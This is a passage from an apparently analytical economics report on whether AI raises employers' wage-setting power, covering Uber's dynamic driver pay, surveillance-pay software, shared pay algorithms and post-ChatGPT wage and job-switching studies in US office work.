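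Agents' other options also depend on how many support jobs there are. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. But Rogelberg's (2026) *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that overseas call-centre employment is still growing quickly. If Revelio Labs is right, agents may be getting fewer offers even where the tool has made them more employable.

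### How to measure the effect on η

To test the two predictions, a researcher would have to vary pay as well as access to the tool. In *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, Emanuel and Harrington study the effect of pay at a warehouse company. A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved departures, from which they infer a short-run elasticity of about nine. This counts only departures, and the usual doubling to account for hiring brings it close to the 17 that Caldwell and colleagues report.

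An AI study would need to measure how pay affects departures among agents with and without the tool. A company could give the tool to a random half of its agents and a 10% raise to half of each group. If the tool widened agents' choice of employers, the raise would prevent more departures among agents who had it. If the tool only made agents easier to replace, the raise would have the same effect in both groups, but the company would gradually stop paying extra to keep people. Support centres already record how many issues each agent resolves, which would help distinguish a change in η from a change in the value of the work.

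Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose a quarter of agents would leave if they got no raise. A 10% raise would cut that to about 21.7% if η is 3, and to about 21.2% if η is 3.5. Detecting this half-point difference with the usual 80% probability would take more than 800,000 agents. A trial with 5,172 agents could reliably detect only a much bigger change, such as a rise in η from 3 to about 10.

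It might be more practical to vary the pay in job advertisements, since far more people apply for jobs than leave them, and to combine results from many companies. The researcher should also introduce the tool in some towns and not others, because a trial inside one company would hardly change the agents' options elsewhere and would miss much of the effect.

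## Pay set by algorithm in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft make each driver a new pay offer for every trip, and their software can base it on what drivers have accepted before. If the software could predict the least each driver would accept, the company could pay exactly that and leave drivers with no rent, even if η never changed. UK trip records show that most of the drivers studied earned less per hour after Uber began varying its share of each fare, but they do not show that Uber pays each driver the least she would accept.

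### One wage or ten

Suppose ten people would each add $20 an hour to a firm. The first would work there for $10, the second for $11, and so on up to $19. If the firm has to pay everyone the same, it can make at most $30 an hour, which it does by paying $14 and hiring five people. A sixth person would join for $15, but the firm would then have to pay the other five an extra dollar too, so hiring her would cost $20, exactly what she adds.

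A firm that knew the lowest pay each person would accept could hire the sixth for $15 without raising anyone else's pay. It would hire all ten and earn $55.

| | One wage of $14 | One wage of $15 | A separate wage for each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Average hourly pay | $14 | $15 | $14.50 |
| Total worker rents per hour | $10 | $15 | $0 |
| Firm's hourly profit | $30 | $30 | $55 |
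| Average markdown | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |

A researcher who looked only at average pay or the average markdown would see nothing unusual, because under individual pay both fall between the two one-wage cases. Tracking the same workers would show that the original five now average $12, down from $14, while the five newcomers average $17.

With individual pay, the firm employs five more people and produces more, but the new workers earn only the least they would accept, so they are no better off than before. The firm gets the whole gain from hiring them, plus the $10 in rents that the original five workers have lost.

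Joan Robinson thought in 1933 that perfect wage discrimination, in which an employer pays each worker the least she would accept, was probably rare, though employers might often manage a cruder version, such as one wage for men and another for women. Software can only estimate a worker's minimum, and its errors leave her some pay above it. For example, say a worker's labor is worth $20 to the firm, and the software estimates her minimum at $12 when it is equally likely to be $11, $12 or $13. An offer of $13 always succeeds and earns the firm $7. An offer of $12 earns $8 but fails a third of the time, so it earns about $5.30 on average. The firm therefore offers $13, which is on average a dollar more than her minimum.

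If the firm lost nothing when a worker refused an offer, it would do better to start at $11 and raise the offer each time she said no. An ordinary employer who tried this could lose a good applicant. But a ride-hailing driver has about 15 seconds to accept a trip, and if she refuses, the company can offer it to someone else.

### From fixed rates to upfront offers

Uber originally paid drivers by the mile and the minute and kept a fixed share of the fare, so a driver earned more whenever Uber charged the passenger more. Uber's share in the UK was 20% and later 25%, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

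In the United States, Uber loosened the link between fares and drivers' pay in late 2017, according to *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, an early draft of Caldwell and Oehlsen's Uber study (2018). In the UK, Uber began quoting a price before each trip in 2020 and made its commission variable in 2022, according to *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a Worker Info Exchange International page that recruits drivers for a lawsuit against the company. Binns and colleagues say that what Uber calls dynamic pricing began in London in early 2023. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and factors that Uber does not disclose.

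Weil (2026), in *Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*, writes that Uber and Lyft aim to pay the least that will bring out enough drivers at any moment. As the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in its case against the two companies, he had access to internal company data, so he is well informed but not neutral. He adds that drivers earn nothing while they wait for a trip, so extra drivers cost the companies almost nothing and make it more likely that someone will accept a low offer.

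Pay can change from moment to moment without being set individually for each driver. If every driver near a stadium gets one offer at 10pm and a lower one at 11pm, the company still pays a single wage at any given time. Under individual pay, two drivers parked side by side would get different offers for the same trip.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive, who told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could mean offering a driver who is heading home a trip in that direction, which could benefit both sides, or paying her less for the trip because she is likely to accept it. In a 2024 video by the media organisation More Perfect Union, seven Uber drivers in one room compared their pay, and drivers took the results as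 proof of different pay for the same work. But the sample was very small, and a few seconds' delay could also change a price.

### What British drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues obtained better data by using people's right under UK law to see the records a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers, whose records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

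Counting all the time a driver was logged in and available, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14% after inflation. Counting only the time spent driving to passengers or carrying them, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Neither measure deducts costs such as fuel and insurance.

The two measures together imply that drivers were busy about 60% of the time before the change and 53% after it, so roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many more people, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Most of the fall could therefore have happened without individual pay, although Uber would have had less reason to recruit so many drivers if it had been required to pay them for waiting time.

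Uber's average share of the fare across trips stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, so the average across trips understates its share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

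Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip rose by 38% after it introduced dynamic pricing, from £8.47 (2020 to early 2022) to £11.70. They do not mention adjusting for inflation, and UK prices rose by about a quarter between the two periods, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

For 114 drivers, the records covered every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, and 93 of them ended up worse off. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although pay fell by £1.45 for this group and £3.14 for all drivers. Perhaps they adjusted only the £3.14 figure for inflation.

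They also found that drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had stayed. This fits the ten-worker example, where the original workers lose and the newcomers cost more. Uber could also have been favouring new drivers to get them started, as many companies do with new recruits.

Another result is some evidence against large personal differences in pay. A statistical model trained on more than 60 features of each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day, explained 86% of the variation in pay within each of 2022 and 2023, and 89% within 2024. If Uber had begun paying drivers very different amounts for similar trips, these features should have explained less. The model could still miss a modest personal discount, since most of the variation comes from differences in trip length. The data also leave out what other drivers would have been offered for the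 same trip.

However, a model trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting pay in 2023, so experienced drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which trips were worth taking.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand or in the number of drivers. It also covers only 258 of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may be unhappier with Uber than most.

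Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. Seeing the offer helps a driver who can compare it with one from another app. But the ten workers in the example also know their pay before they accept, and they still get no rent.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries, arguing that Uber's automated pay and job allocation break data protection law. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports an estimate by Oxera, a consultancy the claimants hired, that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. Uber has rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber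 faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). The same campaigners were behind both the Oxera estimate and the Oxford-led study, so the estimate does not independently confirm the study. The estimate also covers two years before dynamic pricing reached London.

In the United States, customer prices on ride-hailing and delivery apps rose nearly 10% in 2025, while drivers' pay grew less than half as fast, according to *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) from the data company Gridwise. Some of the increase that did not go to drivers could have gone to costs such as insurance.

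### How drivers respond to pay and to a rival app

A company that wants to pay each driver the least she would accept has to know how drivers respond to different offers. In experiments in Boston in 2016 and Houston in 2017, Caldwell and Oehlsen offered randomly chosen Uber drivers a week without Uber's fee, which raised hourly earnings by 25% to 39%. About 60% of these drivers accepted the offer.

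Some drivers could not have switched to Lyft. In Boston, Uber accepted cars from model year 2001 or later, but Lyft required 2004 or later. In Houston, Lyft did not operate between November 2016 and May 2017.

When Lyft was not operating in Houston, a 10% rise in pay led women to drive about 7% more hours and men about 3% more. Drivers who could also work for Lyft responded more strongly to changes in pay, especially younger drivers. Women were no less willing than men to switch between companies, so Caldwell and Oehlsen conclude that a ride-hailing company would have no reason to pay women less.

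If Uber set pay individually, it would have a reason to pay less to drivers who cannot use Lyft. At the markdowns in the 2026 version of the study, a driver whose work is worth $30 an hour to Uber would get about $9.60 without access to a rival app and $15 with it. During the experiments, Uber's fee depended on the city and when a driver had joined, not on the age of her car. A driver whose 2002 car was too old for Lyft had the same pay formula as drivers who could switch, so she benefited from Uber's need to keep them. Uber knows how old each driver's car is, and setting pay individually would remove that protection.

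Both estimates probably overstate the long-run markdown, because they come from week-long offers. *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Jack Fisher, 2025) uses public data to estimate that Uber's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15%. The model assumes that the platform chooses a commission rate, so it describes the old pay system better than one in which Uber sets fares and pay separately.

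Uber was already varying some pay from driver to driver in 2017. Twice a week it offered drivers bonuses for completing a set number of trips, and drivers with the same target typically got one of two amounts. Caldwell and Oehlsen found that drivers offered the larger bonus were statistically indistinguishable from those offered the smaller one, given their past driving, so similar drivers could earn different amounts for the same number of trips. Uber did not set these bonuses at the least each driver would accept, but a company would need random variation like this to learn who drives more for extra money and who would have driven anyway.

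Oehlsen used to work for Uber, and the research relied on a data agreement with the company. Caldwell and Oehlsen say that outside parties reviewed the paper before release only to check for confidential information.

### "Surveillance pay" in other industries

The law professor Veena Dubal objects to algorithmic pay even if average pay does not fall. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she argues that companies use detailed data on workers to set pay by hidden formulas, so workers earn different amounts for much the same work and cannot predict their income. She thinks this breaks the link between hard work and higher pay, and violates the idea behind equal-pay laws even where it is legal. Drivers who find that others earn more for the same work may also blame themselves or each other, which makes it harder to organise.

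Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón develop the argument in Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*. They describe a part-time Lyft driver who drove every Saturday until she had made $200. Within two months she was making up to $50 less per shift, and over the next year her Saturday earnings fell by another $50, so she began driving on Sundays too. If the software had detected her target, it could have got more hours out of her by paying her less. But she would have seen the same decline if pay had fallen generally or more drivers had been competing for trips.

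Dubal and Negrón also reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers, and judged that 20 were at high risk of enabling what they call surveillance pay. Five of the 20 made products for customer service, four for health care, one for deliveries and one for manufacturing, and the other nine sold across industries. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most products did not let workers see how the software affected their pay. They name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers that use such tools.

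The review shows that software able to link monitoring to pay is sold well beyond ride-hailing, but not how many employers use it to set pay or how wages change when they do. Dubal and Negrón infer use from what the products can do. They "suspect" that customers of six vendors use the products for pay decisions, even though those products were not part of a pay system based on performance scores. The 20 vendors are 4% of those reviewed, but that figure doesn't measure the share of employers or workers affected.

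Their definition also covers two practices with different effects on worker rents. A call centre that uses software to score calls and pays a bonus for high scores is paying for performance. The scores may be unfair or wrong, but the bonus does not depend on how little the agent would accept. A call centre that gives an agent a smaller raise because software predicts she will stay anyway is using its monopsony power over her. Readers cannot tell from the review which practice employers are using. Only payroll records matched to the software's recommendations could show that.

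Predicting the lowest pay an individual will accept is probably much harder outside ride-hailing. Drivers in the Oxford-led study averaged about 5,800 trips, and each trip gave Uber another example of pay that a driver had accepted. An ordinary employer makes a worker one offer when it hires her and perhaps one a year after that, so it would have to guess her minimum mainly from how similar people had behaved. Her colleagues might also find out what she earns.

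### Employers that use the same pay software

Setting pay separately for each worker lets an employer use more of the power it already has. If rival employers all take pay recommendations from the same software, they may stop competing for workers, which would lower η itself.

Suppose four equal employers hire everyone in an occupation and the market-wide elasticity is 0.5. Each employer then faces an η of 2 and pays $20 to a worker who adds $30. If all four follow recommendations designed to maximise their combined profit, they behave like a single employer with an η of 0.5 and pay $10. The HHI would stay at 0.25 because there would still be four equal employers.

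This is an extreme case. Each employer could gain by quietly offering $11 and hiring the others' staff, so the arrangement works only if employers mostly follow the recommendations. Pay software can also raise pay, by showing an employer that it is losing people because rivals pay more.

Recent court cases have been about prices rather than wages. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a claim that Las Vegas casino hotels had used shared software to raise room prices. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, one question in such cases is whether it is enough to allege that each user knew others were using the same algorithm.

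On July 29, 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026), the customers alleged that competing hotels gave one vendor current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, received recommendations based on it, and usually followed them. The court found the allegations specific enough for the case to continue but did not decide whether the software was unlawful.

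Customers and other private plaintiffs filed dozens of such suits in 2025, in industries including housing, hotels, health care, mortgage lending and equipment rental, according to Bloomberg Law's *Algorithmic Price-Setting Gets Antitrust Scrutiny Across Sectors* (2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks plaintiffs and regulators may extend the reasoning in some of the housing cases to algorithms in other fields. If they apply it to wages, the outcomes are likely to depend largely on whether employers gave the vendor current, non-public pay data and how often they paid what it recommended.

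## Office work in the United States after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its language models can draft, summarise, calculate and write code, so they affect most office jobs at once, unlike a vehicle tracker or a support assistant. American data since then are the broadest test so far of whether AI has changed η itself. Starting pay has fallen behind in the office jobs where AI could do the most, and workers' decisions to leave a firm now respond less to what it pays. But the estimated rise in employers' power would have cut pay about as much in jobs where AI could do less, so it cannot explain why the exposed jobs fell behind. Payroll records show little effect of AI on pay.

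### Comparing jobs within one firm

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) studies service industries that depend on office work, such as finance, software, real estate and consulting. It uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on median hourly pay and employment in 431 occupations across 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. It also uses data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements, on about 1.7 million combinations of occupation, firm and metropolitan area from 2018 to June 2026. José Azar also worked on the study of robots in American commuting zones.

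The study measures AI exposure with an index by Eloundou and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. For each group in the Revelio data, it averages the index over the detailed job types the group contained on the day ChatGPT was released. It holds that average fixed, so later changes in the group's mix of jobs do not affect it. The index does not show which firms use AI.

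To isolate the effect of exposure, they use fixed effects, which are statistical controls that remove whatever the members of a group have in common. One set removes permanent differences between jobs, so each job's pay is compared with its own past. Others remove whatever happened to a whole firm or metropolitan area in a given year. Suppose a Chicago bank raised starting pay by 6% for security guards and 2% for paralegals. Paralegals would count as having fallen about 4% behind. A bad year for the bank or for Chicago would affect both jobs and cancel out. The official data do not identify firms, so with those data they compare occupations in the same industry and year.

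The results on pay therefore all show only that pay in exposed jobs fell behind pay in other jobs. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), a summary from the business school where Azar and Giné work, however, describes wages in highly exposed sectors as having fallen by 4.9%.

### Pay and employment

Azar and colleagues report their results as the difference between a job at the 10th percentile of exposure and one at the 90th. These percentiles are about 0.6 apart on the index in the official data and 0.43 apart in the Revelio data. The table applies those gaps to their yearly estimates, with 2022 as the base year.

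| Year | Median pay, official data | Starting pay, all new positions | Starting pay, junior | Starting pay, mid-level | Starting pay, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −2.2% | −3.9% | −2.5% | −2.5% | −2.9% |
| 2024 | −6.7% | −4.1% | −3.4% | −1.7% | −1.7% |
| 2025 | −4.9% | −7.7% | −5.4% | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| 2026 | no data | −10.8% | −7.5% | −3.2% | −1.8% |

The official figure for 2023 and the senior figures after 2023 are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Pay in more and less exposed jobs moved together in both datasets between 2018 and 2022, so the gap is less likely to be the continuation of an older trend.

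The result from official data depends heavily on how occupations are weighted. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Azar and colleagues weight occupations to make the two groups similar in broad type and suitability for remote work. On average since 2022, pay in exposed jobs is 4.6% lower with these weights, about 7% lower with an alternative version of them, and only about 1% lower without them. All three estimates are negative, but the official data do not establish the size of the fall.

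Revelio estimates most starting pay from job advertisements, self-reported salaries, visa applications and a government household survey, taking account of the firm, job title, location and seniority. Any error in these estimates that varies with exposure would distort the result. The fall is still 8.7% by 2026 when measured using only the pay that firms stated in advertisements. This is a useful check, though California and Washington began requiring many employers to advertise pay ranges in January 2023, which changed the set of advertisements that include pay.

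The central estimate is that employment in exposed jobs fell by about 11% relative to other jobs, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 10%. The change is therefore not statistically detectable, but the data do not rule out a large drop in demand for exposed work.

Starting pay fell most for junior positions, and not only because young people hold them. It fell for every age group in those positions, with the largest estimated fall among workers over 40. For mid-level positions, the fall was concentrated among workers under 40.

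The fall across all positions in 2026, 10.8%, is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, and weighting the three levels by their shares of new positions gives only about 5%. Some of the gap could come from exposed occupations filling more junior posts and fewer senior ones, which would lower average pay without lowering pay for any given post. Controlling for new workers' education, experience, sex and race barely changes the overall result, but these controls do not include the seniority of the post. Westby and colleagues found that vacancies for junior software developers had fallen relative to senior ones, which is some evidence against such a shift. The separate regressions also cover different sets of jobs, which could explain part of the gap.

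Over the same exposure gap, starting pay fell by about 8% in the information industry, which includes software and media, and by about 5% in finance. It did not fall in administrative services, which include outsourced call centres. It fell by about 6% at firms with more than 250 employees and 3% at firms with fewer than 50. This difference could be because large firms have more power over wages, but it could also be because they adopted AI sooner.

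Pay also fell by about 7% in groups of jobs where workers listed AI skills on their profiles, compared with 3% in groups where nobody did. This is some evidence that AI contributed, since interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But workers may be more likely to list AI skills in industries that were already struggling. Workers who listed AI skills had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than colleagues in the same group of jobs.

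### Fewer people changing employers

Before ChatGPT, about 10% of workers in these data moved to a new employer each year within 90 days of leaving their old one. Afterwards, the rate fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, a drop of 29%. All departures fell by 3.0 points, so direct moves account for almost all of the decline. The share of workers who left and did not start another job within 90 days did not change significantly.

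The decline in job-switching appears in every combination of seniority and age that Azar and colleagues examined. Ahn and Carollo also found that job-switching had fallen more among exposed workers, so this result is better supported than the pay result. The most recent moves may be missing because some people update their online profiles late, but this would create a false gap only if exposed workers had become slower to update than others.

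Pay usually rises when people change employers, and the threat of leaving gives those who stay some leverage. Fewer job changes could therefore hold pay down even without layoffs. But as with the support agents, fewer departures alone do not show that η fell.

### How strongly pay keeps workers

Azar and colleagues estimated how much less likely a worker was to leave in a given year if her firm advertised higher pay for her job. A simple comparison of pay and departures would be misleading because a firm that is losing staff may raise pay to keep them, which would make high pay look like a cause of departures. So they needed differences in pay that were not caused by turnover in the worker's own occupation.

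They used each firm's wage premium, which is how much more or less it pays than other firms for the same worker in the same occupation, place and year. They randomly split occupations into two halves and estimated every firm's premium separately in each. If paralegals fall in one half and programmers in the other, the method uses the premium from the programmers' half for a paralegal at the same firm. A firm that pays programmers well probably pays paralegals well too, but difficulty keeping paralegals did not set the programmers' pay.

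Before ChatGPT, in jobs with average exposure to AI, 10% higher advertised pay reduced a worker's chance of leaving in a given year by about 1.8 percentage points. Afterwards, the reduction was only about 0.9 points. The separation elasticity, which measures the percentage change in departures for a 1% change in pay, averaged 2.3 over the whole period, close to the 2.1 that Bassier, Dube and Naidu found in Oregon. Because it measures a percentage change, it does not automatically fall when fewer workers leave.

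They then allowed the response to vary more flexibly with exposure. The table gives their separation elasticities at the average exposure of each fifth of the sample. The markdowns use the usual approximation that η is twice the separation elasticity. The last column shows how much pay should have fallen under the wage rule if the value of the work had stayed the same.

| Average exposure of each fifth | Separation elasticity before | Separation elasticity after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied pay cut |
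|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.87 | 1.36 | 21.1% | 26.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 20.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.57 | 2.29 | 1.44 | 17.9% | 25.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.65 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 15.9% | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.84 | 5.16 | 2.95 | 8.8% | 14.5% | 6.2% |

The separation elasticity fell by 43% in the most exposed fifth and by 28% in the least exposed. The markdown, which Azar and colleagues measure relative to the wage, rose by 75% in the most exposed fifth and by 38% in the least exposed. They conclude that employers' power grew most where exposure was highest.

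### Why the markdowns cannot explain the pay gap

A large proportional rise in a small markdown lowers a worker's pay only a little. Under the wage rule, the pay of a worker who adds $40 an hour would fall from about $36.50 to $34.20 in the most exposed fifth, and from about $31.60 to $29.20 in the least exposed. Both workers would lose a little over $2, which is a larger share of the lower wage. The most exposed workers began with an η of about 10, where employers have little power, and even after the fall they kept a larger share of what they added than any other group.

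Wider markdowns alone would have raised pay in the most exposed jobs by about 1% relative to the least exposed. Instead, starting pay fell by an average of 5.8% over a similar gap in exposure. Under the wage rule, that fall would require the value of the most exposed workers' output to drop by about 7% relative to that of the least exposed. Lost worker rents or a change in the mix of posts could account for some of the fall in pay.

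The results by seniority also suggest that employers' power was not the main reason for the fall in pay. In highly exposed jobs, both senior and junior workers' departures became much less responsive to pay, but senior starting pay hardly fell. If employers' power were the main reason, senior starting pay should have fallen more.

The markdowns are also uncertain. Azar and colleagues call them illustrative because their study has no data on what workers produce. The doubling shortcut is also unreliable in occupations where firms are hiring less.

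### What weaker demand would do

Azar and colleagues also note that AI may not have increased employers' power directly. If it reduced demand for work exposed to AI, firms would make fewer job offers, and workers would become less willing to leave over pay. Employers might also have become choosier, or workers might struggle to move into less exposed occupations. The estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

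In the Burdett–Mortensen model, weaker demand for workers can lower pay in two ways. In the earlier example, a worker who adds $30 an hour earns $27 on average. If AI lowers what she adds to $27, average pay falls to $24.50 because her work is worth less. If firms also make half as many offers, average pay falls to about $22.70. This further loss of about $1.80 comes from greater monopsony power, which rises only because firms are hiring less.

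By this account, the fall in η does hurt workers but might reverse if hiring recovered, whereas a fall caused by closer monitoring or shared pay software probably would not.

### Interest rates, remote work and a cooling market

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates may have hurt office jobs more than others. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, studies by Iscenko and Curto Millet and by Frank and colleagues both found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. Azar and colleagues partly address this by comparing jobs within firms, which removes the effect of higher rates on a firm as a whole. But higher rates might also lead a firm to cut its analysts before its receptionists, and the comparison would not remove that effect.

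They therefore added controls for everything that happened to an occupation in a given year, first nationally, then in each metropolitan area, and finally within each firm. The effect on starting pay became larger. The full set of controls leaves only differences between detailed types of job within the same official occupation, such as quantitative analysts and fraud examiners, who are both classed as "financial specialists, all other". Interest rates can't easily explain such a difference, but the result depends on Revelio classifying job titles correctly.

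Remote work does not seem to explain the fall in starting pay. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and firms have changed their views on home working since the pandemic, so Azar and colleagues controlled for the share of each occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT. The estimated fall is 5.8% with this control and about 5.4% without it.

A cooling job market is a more serious problem for the elasticities. Autor, Dube and McGrew found that quits became unusually sensitive to pay during the hiring boom after the pandemic. Azar and colleagues estimate one elasticity for the years up to 2022 and another for the years since, so the end of the boom would lower the estimated η even if AI had no effect. The elasticity fell at every level of exposure, as expected if the whole market had cooled.

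If cooling caused all of the 28% fall in the least exposed fifth, and an equal fall in the most exposed fifth, it would have widened the most exposed fifth's markdown from 8.8% to 11.8%. The markdown actually reached 14.5%, so cooling rather than AI would explain about half of the widening. This estimate is rough. AI could help with about 39% of tasks even in the least exposed fifth, so part of the fall there may also be due to AI. But the boom may have been strongest in highly exposed jobs such as programming, in which case cooling would explain more than half.

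Layoffs at technology firms could also weaken the measured relationship between pay and departures, because online profiles usually do not show whether a person quit or lost her job. These firms tend to pay all their staff well, and many hired heavily during the pandemic. If they later dismissed more people than other firms did, departures from well-paying firms would rise, and high pay would seem to do less to retain workers. The controls for each occupation in each year do not remove this problem, because it affects well-paying and badly paying firms differently within the same occupation.

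### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records of actual pay from the payroll company ADP. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month across all industries. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the customer-support assistant.

The study found a large effect on employment only among the youngest workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came from less hiring, since departures fell at every level of exposure.

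Pay moved very little by comparison. Inflation-adjusted base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs for people who stayed at the same firm. Starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure for young people, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older people. This conflicts with the Revelio results, where starting pay fell sharply, most of all among junior workers over 40.

The results may conflict partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare pay trends across groups of occupations in all industries, whereas the Revelio study compares jobs within the same firm in office-based industries. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which firms may have cut instead. But that would not explain why advertised pay fell in the Revelio data, because advertisements usually state base pay too. ADP's records are the better measure of what workers receive, so a 10%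 fall in starting pay remains doubtful until someone finds it in payroll or tax data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for steady pay. Firms may be slow to change wages, so the effect on pay would come later. Or AI may be removing both expert and simple tasks, which can have opposite effects on pay under Autor and Thompson's theory. Either way, less hiring means fewer offers for young workers, so employers' power over them could be growing before it affects their pay.

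The employment result has weaknesses. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI could be hurting graduates, or the occupations with many graduates could be largely the ones exposed to AI. A government survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for a similar period. But in professional, information and financial services, which make up much of the Revelio study, the two sources are close, with gaps of 21 and 23 points.

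In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they cannot yet determine how much of the gap AI caused. They consider it suggestive that the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. But they report that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

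### Other wage studies and the sceptics

Wage studies that use other data or methods disagree about the size of the effect, and one finds the opposite. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) gives the abstract of a follow-up by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín. Using a government household survey, the follow-up finds that going from no AI exposure to full exposure lowered pay by about 8% by 2026. Official employer data show almost the same effect for 2025, but Revelio's data on starting pay show a drop of about 23% for 2026. New hires' pay may adjust faster, but the difference is also a reason to be cautious about the Revelio figures.

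According to the follow-up, college graduates earned about 87% more than other workers in 2022 and 78% more in 2026. The three economists attribute 28% of the decline to AI exposure, which is higher in graduate jobs, but describe the result as noncausal. The blogger who posted the abstract doubts that AI is driving the change but gives no reasons.

An earlier version of the main study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, compared whole firms instead of jobs within them. Average wages at exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to other firms, and starting pay fell by 6.3% for junior workers and 5.9% for mid-level workers. In the new version, the fall for mid-level workers is about half as large, even though the data cover a longer period. The change of method therefore affects the estimates for workers above the most junior grades.

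*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT and that unemployment did not change. It compares each exposed group with an average of less exposed occupations, weighted to match its past. It bases its measure of exposure on how people actually use an AI model, not on what a model could do. That choice may matter a good deal. When Azar and colleagues replaced their own measure with one of actual use, their estimate shrank from −0.140 to −0.041, although the two measures are on different scales. Earnings may have risen early on because AI made people more productive, before employers cut back on hiring.

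Brookings considers all the evidence on jobs inconclusive. Measures of exposure and use rank some occupations very differently. Many clerical jobs, for example, have high potential exposure but low actual use. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic or how much they depend on immigrant workers. These are good reasons to doubt any single estimate, but they apply less to the comparison of detailed job types within one firm, which removes most of these differences. The argument that lasting effects would take years to appear is also weaker now, because the gap among young workers widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

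Evidence from other countries is thin. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, reports that Klein Teeselink found large falls in junior hiring at exposed British firms. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in junior hiring between firms that had adopted AI and those that had not. Chandar suggests that the results may differ because of the countries' institutions, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods. Comparing adopters with other firms could also miss a loss of workers' outside options, because a Danish accountant's chances of a better offer depend on hiring at all firms, including those that have not adopted AI.

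None of these studies estimates η separately for each year, which would help distinguish the effect of AI from the end of the hiring boom. Payroll records could allow this because they show what people earn and when they leave. If departures were about as sensitive to pay in 2018 and 2019 as they are now, the fall since 2022 would mostly reflect the end of the boom. If they were much more sensitive then, and only in jobs exposed to AI, AI would be the more likely cause.

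## AI in job search and hiring

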